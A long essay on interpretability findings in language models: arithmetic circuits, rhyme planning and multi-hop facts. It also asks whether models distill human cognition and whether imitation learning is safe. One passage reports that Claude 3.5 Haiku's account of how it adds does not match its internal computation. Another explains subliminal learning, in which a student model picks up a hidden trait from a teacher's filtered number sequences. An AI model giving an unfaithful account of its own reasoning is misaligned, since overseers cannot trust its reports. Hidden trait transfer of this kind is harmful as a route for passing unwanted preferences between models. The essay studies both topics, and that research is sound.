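If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore no feature can detect a sum in one step, and features for particular pairs provide the intermediate step.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same kinds of features as before, so the reply is a poor description of what happened inside the model, although it is a good prediction of what a person would write. They explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

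The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no sums. In one list of scientific references, an entry for the journal *Polymer* gives the volume number, 36, and later the year, 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Few players of the token game would have known when *Polymer* was founded or thought to do the sum.

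### A helix or a bag of heuristics?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, represent numbers. They found that the vector for a number a contains these quantities:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock that completes a turn every T units. Together, these quantities form a kind of helix, which takes nine values to describe.

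On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles sum to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. These angles sum to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

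To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with a helix for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 at the best layer. Inserting the complete vector from the sum with the right number raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. They also identified which layers build the helix for the answer, but not how those layers combine the two numbers. They suspect the layers use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

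Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, and 158 gets the highest score because it fits the most patterns. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B to simple rules like these. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. The researchers call the models' approach a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a proper algorithm.

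In all three accounts, the model works out the size of the answer and properties such as its last digit in parallel, then combines them. A neuron for even numbers can use the circle with T = 2, and a neuron for answers ending in 5 can use the one with T = 10. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that resemble the heuristics, and suggest that the helix may describe the representation those features work on. But the helix doesn't explain everything they found, such as features for sums that begin with 9, which have no simple description in terms of circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves say that adding angles may be only one of several methods in the same model.

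None of the three studies found the model carrying digit by digit, but this may be partly due to how the models tokenize numbers. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the Llama models all encode any number below 100 as one token, so they never receive its digits separately. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with single-digit tokens might work differently. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that another Llama model represents information about carrying when it adds longer numbers, though that alone doesn't show that it follows the school method.

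GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are base models, so they learned these methods from next-token prediction alone. The earliest saved copy of Pythia-6.9B that was good at arithmetic already used mainly the heuristics.

### How people add

People don't always add by carrying, either. In 1984, the psychologists Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed that children choose among several strategies, such as recalling a sum or counting on their fingers. *A Small Math Model* (2025) implements this theory in a network inspired by language models. Most adults know the sums of one-digit numbers by heart, and Haiku has memorised them too.

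People can also estimate a sum without calculating it. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that the brain handles approximate size separately from exact arithmetic. In 1991, he and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who could no longer do even simple sums exactly but could still tell when an answer was far off. Similarly, when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the last-digit path in Haiku, the estimate stayed mostly intact.

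The model's method is therefore unusual mainly in how it combines the parts. People usually estimate that 36 + 59 is a bit over 90 instead of calculating the sum, or to check it. Haiku computes a rough sum and the last digit at the same time, then combines them to get the exact answer. The circle with T = 5 also has no counterpart in school arithmetic, although Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits repeat every 10 and every 100 units in much the same way.

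Comparing mistakes would better test how similar the methods are. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59. Haiku could also answer 85 if its estimate fell below 90, because 85 would then be the closest number ending in 5. But people make this mistake only when there is something to carry. Haiku's estimate could be too low on any sum, so it should also sometimes answer 85 for 41 + 54, which needs no carrying. None of the three studies of models compared mistakes this way.

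Haiku's false account of its own method is not strong evidence that it differs from people. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. A person who says "I carried the one" may also be reciting the method they learned at school.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, which helped set up the comparison with a rabbit. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

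When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot couplet, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one.

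Other models plan less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes both the later word and the words that lead up to it. They tested the Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next words should be "an accountant". The model with 14 billion weights had features for "accountant" that made "an" more likely, and switching them off made "an" less likely. English speakers also need some idea of the next word to choose between "a" and "an". When completing couplets, the Qwen models often settled on a rhyme early but seldom shaped the rest of the line around it.

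A model can also contain information about a rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme word from a model's vector at the line break. The classifiers did well on the largest models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Ma and Rui then replaced this vector with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing it at the best layer switched 63% of second lines to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none switched. Those two models switched only when Ma and Rui changed the vector of the word that ended the first line, so they seem to refer back to that word when they need a rhyme. Like these classifiers, encoding models of the brain can show that information is present but not that it is used.

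*What's the plan?* (2026) describes a similar difference between two smaller models. A feature in Gemma2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night" and is also active at the end of a couplet's first line when the next line needs that rhyme. The closest equivalent in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the line break. Models can therefore find rhymes by different steps. Some poets probably pick the rhyme first, as Haiku does, but not all language models do.

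### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, and Haiku takes a similar step. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

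Haiku also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so it combines an inference with what may be a memorised association between the two cities. People might well do the same, since someone who has often heard the two names together may think of Austin before working anything out.

The intermediate step seems to be common, at least for questions about capitals. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group and label the features in circuit graphs, which researchers usually do by hand. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, their method found a group of features for the intermediate place. Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer by replacing the intermediate step, which is stronger evidence than finding the step in a graph.

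The model's steps resemble human reasoning, but any system that stores "Dallas is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin" as separate facts, even a simple database, has to go through Texas to combine them. The differences from human reasoning are more informative. Earlier studies that Lindsey and colleagues cite found that models sometimes fail at two-step questions because they complete the first step in too late a layer. The model may have stored the second fact, but the layers that could retrieve it have already run. A person who is slow to remember that Dallas is in Texas can still go on to recall the capital.

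### What tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show that a model can take certain steps, but not how often it does. The researchers call the examples a biased sample and say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Their most consistent finding was that the computation is complex even for simple prompts.

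Some parts are missing because the second network doesn't fully match the original model. In an 18-layer model, replacing the feed-forward parts with features preserved the top guess only about half the time on prompts that left out the easiest tokens. When the researchers trace a prompt, they add a correction for the difference, but they can't interpret the correction. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they show what information moves from one token to another but not why.

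Researchers are also more likely to find steps they can recognise. They name the features and decide which ones belong together, and a group they label "Texas" may contain features that respond to something narrower, such as Texan law. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their study of arithmetic, where they defined their rules by looking for patterns that made sense to them. They could not clearly identify a pattern in the 9% of important neurons that fit none of the rules, even though the right answers and possible methods in arithmetic are unusually well understood.

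### Do better models become harder to interpret?

Chris Olah, a co-author of both Haiku studies, conjectured years earlier that models become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder to understand beyond it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but stressed that it was his own interpretation of Olah's thinking. In this account, very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. Stronger models have clearer concepts, as Olah had observed in image classifiers. Beyond human level, he expected the concepts to be "still crisp but now quite alien".

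Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that if small language models already predict text better than people, they may be on the part of Olah's curve where understanding gets harder. In the paper, they say only that this is worth bearing in mind, and that people who study a model's internals should expect the model to have more information about a text than they do. In the discussion of the original forum post, one of them went further, saying that even small models probably contain abstractions that people can't easily understand.

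The circuits described here give this idea only limited support. GPT-J outscored every player in the token game, and the other models in these studies are probably better than people at predicting text too. Yet researchers can recognise many of the models' concepts, including Texas, rabbits and numbers ending in 6. The helix comes closest to a crisp but alien concept, since people don't learn to add by rotating angles, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow it.

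Some features also become more general in larger models. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku shares more features between the English, French and Chinese versions of a text than a smaller model does. When they replaced Haiku's antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, it gave synonyms in all three languages. Planning was also more common in larger Qwen-3 models. These results look more like the rising part of Olah's curve, even though the models are probably already better than humans at next-token prediction.

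One reason may be that a model can predict better than people without having stranger concepts. Much of the models' advantage seems to come from memory, and knowing more names and dates doesn't require new kinds of ideas. In the *Polymer* example, most readers couldn't make the prediction, but they could easily understand each step. It's also possible that "human level" in Olah's conjecture refers to general ability, in which case the 2022 results don't show that models had reached the turning point.

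But the successful cases can't rule out alien concepts, because those concepts would most likely be in the parts that researchers failed to explain. The second network's error was about 11.5% for the small 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, even though it had three times as many features for Haiku. More capable models may be harder to describe, or Haiku may have needed still more features, since adding features reduced the error in both models.

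Hubinger suggested that the fall in Olah's curve might only reflect the limits of human observers, and that people with help from AI might continue to understand stronger models. Patel and colleagues have automated part of this work, and the resulting groups of features scored as high for interpretability in their automated tests as groups made by people. A language model that labels features in ordinary English could still give a familiar name to an unfamiliar concept. A stricter test would measure how well people can use the labels to predict the effect of changing a feature, across randomly chosen prompts and models of several sizes.

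## Whether language models distill human cognition

Some researchers argue that training on human text turns a language model into a partial copy of the minds that wrote it. They call this distillation, after a technique for transferring one neural network's abilities to another. There is good evidence that language models acquire many human concepts, but much less evidence that they acquire human reasoning steps or values.

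### How one network learns from another

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used "distillation" to mean training a small network, the student, on the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. If the networks classify photographs, an ordinary label for a photograph of a BMW gives only the right answer. The teacher also gives a small probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot", so the student learns that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

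Training reduces the student's cross-entropy loss, using the teacher's probabilities in place of the true ones. The smallest probabilities hardly affect this loss, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both networks during training, which spreads probability more evenly over the categories. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the standard loss also includes a term for matching the correct labels when they are available.

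On images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors in testing, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. Trained to match the large network's probabilities, the smaller one made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It could still learn about 3s because the large network gave some 2s a higher probability of being a 3 than others. It did badly on 3s until the researchers raised a constant in its score for that digit, using the test images to choose the value. It then recognised 98.6% of 3s.

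Even so, a student copies only its teacher's outputs. Hinton and colleagues treat a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever weights produce it. In a speech recognition experiment, their teacher averaged the predictions of ten networks. It classified 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 60.8% for a single student and 58.9% for a single network with ordinary training. The student was no larger than any one of the ten networks, so it can hardly have repeated all their computations. Distillation in the strict sense therefore doesn't guarantee that a student uses its teacher's algorithm.

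### What a text leaves out

Training on text provides less information than training on a teacher network's probabilities. Suppose people would continue a sentence with "hive" 60% of the time, "swarm" 30% and "nest" 10%. A teacher network would supply all three numbers, but a text contains only the word that one writer chose. If the same context appeared thousands of times, the average loss would approach the loss calculated from the full probabilities, and the model would learn the same distribution. Long contexts almost never recur, so the model has to combine evidence from similar ones, which takes far more data.

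In distillation, a student network receives the same input as its teacher, such as a photograph. A language model receives only the text so far, while the writer also had memories, surroundings and something to say, and more training data can't remove that difference. For example, a woman who writes "Sorry I'm late, but" knows what delayed her. The model's input doesn't include the reason, and its training data comes from millions of people who were late for different reasons, so its target is a mixture of writers rather than any one person's mind.

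Writers also leave out most of their thinking. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fill in the background knowledge and reasoning that seemed to lie behind passages of mathematical web text. A model with 1.1 billion weights scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, after further training on the expanded text, compared with 5.7% after further training on the original text alone.

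Part of that gain probably came from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge of mathematics. When the researchers instead used paraphrases in a step-by-step style, the score was 19.4%, so the filled-in thoughts added six points. These thoughts were also a model's reconstruction, and nobody knows how closely they resembled what the writers had thought. Still, the result suggests that a finished text lacks steps that would help a learner.

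### The case for distillation

Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, argues that training a model on the internet produces a partial emulation of people. He says this is the same as copying a set of networks whose weights we can't see by training a new network on many examples of their partial inputs and outputs. He says that this view correctly predicted many human-like quirks in models, such as writing poems but struggling to multiply numbers, and responding to flattery.

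Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that language models resemble people because of how they learn as well as the data they learn from. Brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, and to a lesser extent from reward. AI researchers arrived at this method by looking for whatever worked on language, not by trying to copy the brain, and Pope infers that few learning processes work well enough to produce a powerful mind. Training on human text then makes the models even more like people.

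"Distilling human cognition" could mean acquiring human concepts, reasoning steps or values. A model has the human concept of a promise if it groups cases as people do. It has human reasoning steps if it works out whether someone broke a promise the way a person would. It has human values if it is inclined to keep promises. A model could have the first two without the third, just as a novelist can use the concept of a swindle, and perhaps a swindler's reasoning, to write a convincing swindler without being inclined to swindle anyone.

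The argument for any of these versions needs three premises:

1. Human thought causes much of the text on the internet.
2. Predicting text well requires modelling what caused it.
3. The model that training finds resembles the cause.

Max H (2023) argues in *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* that a system can predict a process well without being structured like it, and that current language models are not a distillation of human minds. He limits his argument to how a model predicts the next token or the next few, and sets aside what happens when it writes out its reasoning at length.

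### Do good predictors know the causes?

People wrote most of the text, but their thoughts are not its only cause. Max H quotes Cleo Nardo, another forum writer, who suggested imagining that the whole universe wrote the internet and that humans are just the part that touches the keyboard. The word "Austin" follows "the capital of Texas is" because of a fact about Texas, whoever is writing. A model could therefore learn much more about the causes of text by learning about the world than by learning about minds.

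Many people assume that good prediction requires modelling causes. Yudkowsky quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that text is the shadow of the processes that produced it, and that learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in a case where the cause is known exactly. They trained a transformer on orbits of planets around a sun, simulated using Newton's law of gravitation. It learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. To find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, they trained it a little further on a small set of examples of the force acting on a planet. A model that already represented forces should have generalised well from these examples, but this one predicted forces poorly. When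 the researchers searched for a formula that fit its predictions, the result did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

They found something similar in the board game Othello. Their models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the full position on the board. Two positions with the same legal moves can differ in many other ways, but predicting the next legal move doesn't require distinguishing them.

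These results show that a model can predict accurately without knowing the cause. They are weaker evidence about language models, because the orbit task was unusually easy to do without that knowledge. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a simple ellipse, and the astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict such paths before anyone knew Newton's law. In ordinary text, one cause affects many words. If a character in a novel secretly hates her brother, this changes what she says, what she leaves out and how she behaves at his wedding. A model that represents the hatred can improve all of these predictions at once, whereas a model that doesn't would have to learn a separate rule of thumb for each. The step through Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuit is an example of a model using such an intermediate fact.

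### Do good predictors resemble what they predict?

Max H's clearest thought experiment is a model trained only on the output of computer programs. Suppose a log contains the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12. A programmer might guess that a loop is adding 3 each time, and run the loop mentally. Someone else might recognise the three times table. Both would predict 15. Max H expects a language model to work more like the second person, by interpolating between logs it has memorised. But even the programmer doesn't execute the loop as machine code, as the computer's processor did. A system can therefore use a correct model of a cause to get the right answer without following the same steps as the cause.

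Yudkowsky makes the same point with a flint handaxe. Someone who can predict how the flint will chip doesn't do it by behaving like flint. He also describes an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes. She can play him, mistakes included, without being as prone to error as he is.

Predicting a person may be different from predicting flint, because people can imagine themselves in another person's place. This works well because both people have the same kind of mind, which a newly initialised transformer doesn't have. If the transformer ends up reasoning like a person, that must be because human-like reasoning is an efficient way for a transformer to predict text, and the premises above don't establish that it is.

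In another thought experiment, Max H imagines an alien civilisation whose engineers train a transformer on their own internet, and asks whether the model would think more like the aliens or more like our language models. If it would be more like our models, then a model's design and training task determine how it works more than who wrote its training text does. Max H leaves the question open, and allows that all capable minds might turn out to be similar. He also asks whether a model trained on both human and alien text could translate between them. The linguist Daniel Everett has demonstrated how to learn an unfamiliar language by talking with one of its speakers, without any shared language. A model in pretraining can't ask anyone questions, so it would have to learn to translate in some other way.

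Some models are trained on sequences that nobody wrote. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tests whether Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA, can work out a rule from examples in its input, as language models can. The researchers invented 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for example by reversing it. They gave each model examples of a rule, then a new string to apply it to. They wrote the strings as DNA letters for Evo2 and as ordinary digits for the language model Qwen3.

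In both models, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. Evo2 did best at copying and at local changes, while Qwen3 was better when the output depended on a single digit or on a summary of the whole string, such as which digit was more common. A model can acquire some ability to infer rules from examples without any human text, even though this looks like a very human skill. So finding this ability in a language model is not evidence that it came from people. The study compared only accuracy, however, and the two models may find the rules in different ways.

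Max H also imagines a model trained on a long series of brain scans to predict the next piece of a scan instead of the next word. He thinks such a model might imitate people even better, and that some of its features might resemble those of the brain. Scans would rule out many accounts of a thought that fit the written words equally well. But the model would still only have to predict the scans, and one voxel of an fMRI scan combines the activity of a great many neurons, so quite different computations could produce the same image.

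### Shared mistakes

Cannell's best evidence is that models make human-like mistakes. Max H replies that there are many ways to get something wrong, and that two systems of similar ability will often fail on the same problems whatever their methods. One of his examples is a session in the programming language Python:

- Set a to 3 and b to 5.
- Swap a and b.
- Divide a by b.

The correct answer is 5/3, or about 1.67. Someone who overlooked the swap would answer 0.6. In a session like this one, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered 1.0. A hurried programmer might make the same mistake by rounding 5/3 down, or by losing track of one variable and dividing a number by itself. We can't tell from the answer alone which of these happened in the model, or whether either did.

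A shared mistake is stronger evidence of a shared method when systems with other methods rarely make it. Suppose a person, and any system using the same method, would make a certain mistake 30% of the time. If systems with other methods would make it 25% of the time, seeing it in a model is only weak evidence that the model uses the person's method. If they would make it only 1% of the time, the mistake is 30 times as likely under the same method, which is strong evidence. Difficulty with long multiplication is weak evidence, because almost any system that has to answer without working space would find it hard. Overlooking the swap in particular would be closer to strong evidence, because systems with other methods would be less likely to do it.

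The commenter faul_sname, whose example had inspired Max H's, defended a narrower claim: that a language model does the same sort of thing as a person making a snap judgement, often far better than any person could. The commenter compared GPT-4's chess to that of a slightly drunk grandmaster playing a fast game blindfolded, rather than a novice trying hard. To test the claim, the commenter proposed training a person and a transformer on complex but partly predictable sequences from the same process, given to the person as sound and to the transformer as tokens, and checking whether both fail to predict the same parts. Since neither would have seen anyone else's attempts, the test would distinguish mistakes that come from shared methods from those that a model has copied from human text.

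Max H thought such experiments could be informative, but doubted that any comparison of errors would convince him without evidence about the mechanisms. Circuits traced since then partly support his view. Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, although its own explanation describes carrying the one. Models also have quirks that no person has. A reply to Cannell gave the example of the token "SolidGoldMagikarp", which triggered bizarre responses in some GPT models.

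Another commenter answered Max H with a list of more than a dozen studies comparing language models with brains, and argued that the evidence suggests models represent meanings in a fairly human-like way. Max H replied that these studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, while he was comparing models with human thinking as a whole. Simple variables such as sentence length can reproduce much of the match in brain recordings. The rest of the match best fits the claim about concepts. One paper on the list, judging by its title, attributes the similarity mainly to word meanings rather than sentence structure.

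### Does a different task produce a different mind?

Yudkowsky argues that because predicting text is different from and harder than being a human, it would be surprising if GPT models solved it by thinking as humans do. A reviewer of the essay objected that the argument should depend on the task being different, and hardly at all on its being harder. This seems right, because a harder task may only require more of the same kind of thinking. A chess player who moves up to a stronger league needs to see further ahead but can keep using the same methods.

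Whether humans and language models have different tasks depends on which human task we choose. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes several levels. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, much as AI companies design their models to make money. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns during a lifetime by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors, which is close to next-token prediction. What people learn this way doesn't feel like prediction. For example, people don't do sums by wondering which word the teacher will say next, even if that is partly how they learned to do sums.

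Alexander says the same is true of language models. For example, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They found that it represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating the curve. Alexander compares this with research on brain cells that track a person's location, whose activity forms a high-dimensional version of a doughnut's surface. He thinks both systems look about equally strange at this level.

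If Alexander is right, "it only predicts tokens" is no reason to deny that a model thinks. But the mechanisms inside brains and models could both be strange without being alike, and he accepts that their algorithms will differ, in some ways that may matter. His argument also relies on predictive coding, which remains a theory, and on treating sense data and text as similar. A child learns from tens of millions of words, along with sights, sounds and the results of her own actions, while a model learns from trillions of tokens and can't act on anything it reads about.

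Pope's evidence has a related limit. He cites research in which people stitched together parts of networks from different training runs. The results suggest that networks with similar designs and data represent things in similar ways. The brain has a different design and different data, so extending the conclusion to it takes a further step.

Superhuman scores seem at first to count against distillation, since a copy of a reader should predict no better than the reader. But a copy of a crowd could. Suppose half of the texts in a collection use "sofa" and half use "couch". Ann expects "sofa" 90% of the time and Ben expects "couch" 90% of the time. Each has a loss of 0.105 on half of the texts and 2.303 on the other half, an average of 1.204. A predictor that averages their probabilities gives each word 0.5 and has a loss of only 0.693. In general, because the logarithm curves downwards,

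−ln[(a + b)/2] ≤ [−ln a − ln b]/2

so an average of people's probabilities never has a higher loss than its typical member. This is probably not enough to explain all of the models' advantage. In the podcast experiment, combining 50 people's guesses raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, and GPT-3 led the players of the token game by 27.

The rest could come from knowledge and memory. Superhuman scores therefore show that a model is not an exact copy of any one reader, but it could still combine human-like methods with far more reading than any person has done.

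### Traits that pass through numbers

In distillation, a student model that learns to copy a teacher's outputs can also pick up a preference behind them, even when the outputs seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. The student, which starts from the same weights as the teacher, often begins to name the owl as its favourite animal.

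*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the effect to a single vector. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations along this vector, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students no longer acquired the preference.

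A little algebra shows why the shared starting point matters. Let Δ be a small change that gives the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

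Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about, unless the trait has no effect on them at all. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a version of this argument for a single step. If the student had started from other weights, the difference in outputs would mostly reflect the different start, and the same change in weights would do something else. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first step, not a whole training run.

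Feng and colleagues repeated a toy experiment with a network that has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits. They trained a student, which had the same starting weights as the teacher, only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to classify handwritten digits even though it had seen no images of them.

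The effect is much weaker between different models. Feng and colleagues trained two student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The student built on Llama named it in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The Llama result is a small exception to the rule that the models must share a starting point. Each setting had only one training run.

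Even with the same starting point, transfer is unreliable. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the preference often disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. They also concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. However, Feng and colleagues found that a student trained without LoRA also acquires the preference, given enough data. With about 26,000 sequences, such a student named the cat only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest add-on.

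People and language models don't share starting weights or even a design, so hidden traits of human writers are unlikely to pass into models through statistical traces unrelated to meaning. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the signal is so specific to the teacher's network that shuffling the numbers destroys it. These experiments don't support the hope that models absorb an unspoken human decency from the rhythm of our sentences.

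Human text may still pass on traits through its meaning. Feng and colleagues also studied answers to ordinary requests from a teacher model that was fond of Catholicism. Filters had removed every answer that seemed to refer to Catholicism, yet the data still influenced models from other families. About one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When the researchers regenerated the data and filtered it more strictly, the preference became roughly half as strong in one setting. Any model that knows what such words mean can pick up a hint like this. Human writing is full of far more open statements about what people believe and want, and a model can learn from those without a shared starting point. Hinton's student network likewise learned about 3s from a larger network because the larger network's outputs included a probability for 3.

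### Knowing values and having them

The claim about values is the hardest to support, because predicting what people want doesn't require wanting it. A base model has to predict the words of both nurses and swindlers, for example. Critics of the distillation claim have argued online that human intelligence and human values depend on largely separate mechanisms, so a model could share the first without the second. A defender replied that planning involves judging which outcomes are good, so a model that learned to plan from people would probably pick up some of their judgements.

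Subliminal learning offers a small piece of evidence for separating a model's concepts from its preferences. The Qwen model already has the concept of loving cats before any special training, or the instruction to love them would have no effect. It learned that concept from human text, but a much smaller influence, a shift along one direction, can change which animal it prefers. A favourite animal is a trivial preference, though, and an aversion to cruelty might be much harder to shift.

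People also disagree about whether a model's behaviour reveals its values. The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares, who consider language models a noisy source of evidence because developers trained them to imitate people and to come across as friendly. The essay replies that millions of people use these systems every day, in situations absent from the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. This is evidence about how the systems behave, but it is weak evidence about distillation, because nearly all of these people use assistants that developers trained further to be helpful, and the good behaviour could come from that training instead of from human text.

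## What superhuman prediction means for alignment by imitation

Imitation learning means training a system on records of what a demonstrator did so that it acts as the demonstrator would. Some researchers have considered it as a way to make AI safe, because a system that does what a trustworthy person would do should be about as safe as that person. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The main attraction is that a copycat won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* considers a more ambitious version, in which developers train a model to act exactly as a particular AI safety researcher would, even in situations unlike its training data.

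People expect imitation to be safe for two reasons. The first is that if a system acts almost exactly as a trustworthy person would, the results will be almost the same too, whatever happens inside the system. The second is that if a system thinks and wants as a decent person does, it should also behave decently in situations that nobody tested.

*Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023) combines parts of both. It concedes that a single run of a language model imitates only the outputs of human thinking. But a program can chain many runs together, so that the system reasons in English that people can read and check. The post also argues that training a model to predict text puts less pressure on it to make its own plans than training it to achieve goals does.

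### Small errors over many steps

To test the argument from behaviour, we need a measure of how close a model is to the person it imitates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the part of the loss that comes from the model's own errors, is a natural choice because training reduces it. Suppose a model's divergence from a trustworthy writer is 0.01 nats per token. Divergences add up along a text, so the total is 0.1 nats over 10 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000.

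Pinsker's inequality turns this total into a limit on the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the writer and the model give to any event:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Over 10 tokens, the limit is √0.05, or about 0.22. If the writer would insult the reader in 1% of ten-token replies, the model would do so in at most about 23%. Over 1,000 tokens, the limit is 2.24, which is no constraint, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

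For acts that the writer would never take, there is a tighter limit. Let q be the probability that such an act appears somewhere in the model's text. The writer gives texts without the act a total probability of 1, and the model gives them only 1 − q. The divergence is therefore at least −ln(1 − q), which means that

q ≤ 1 − e^(−KL)

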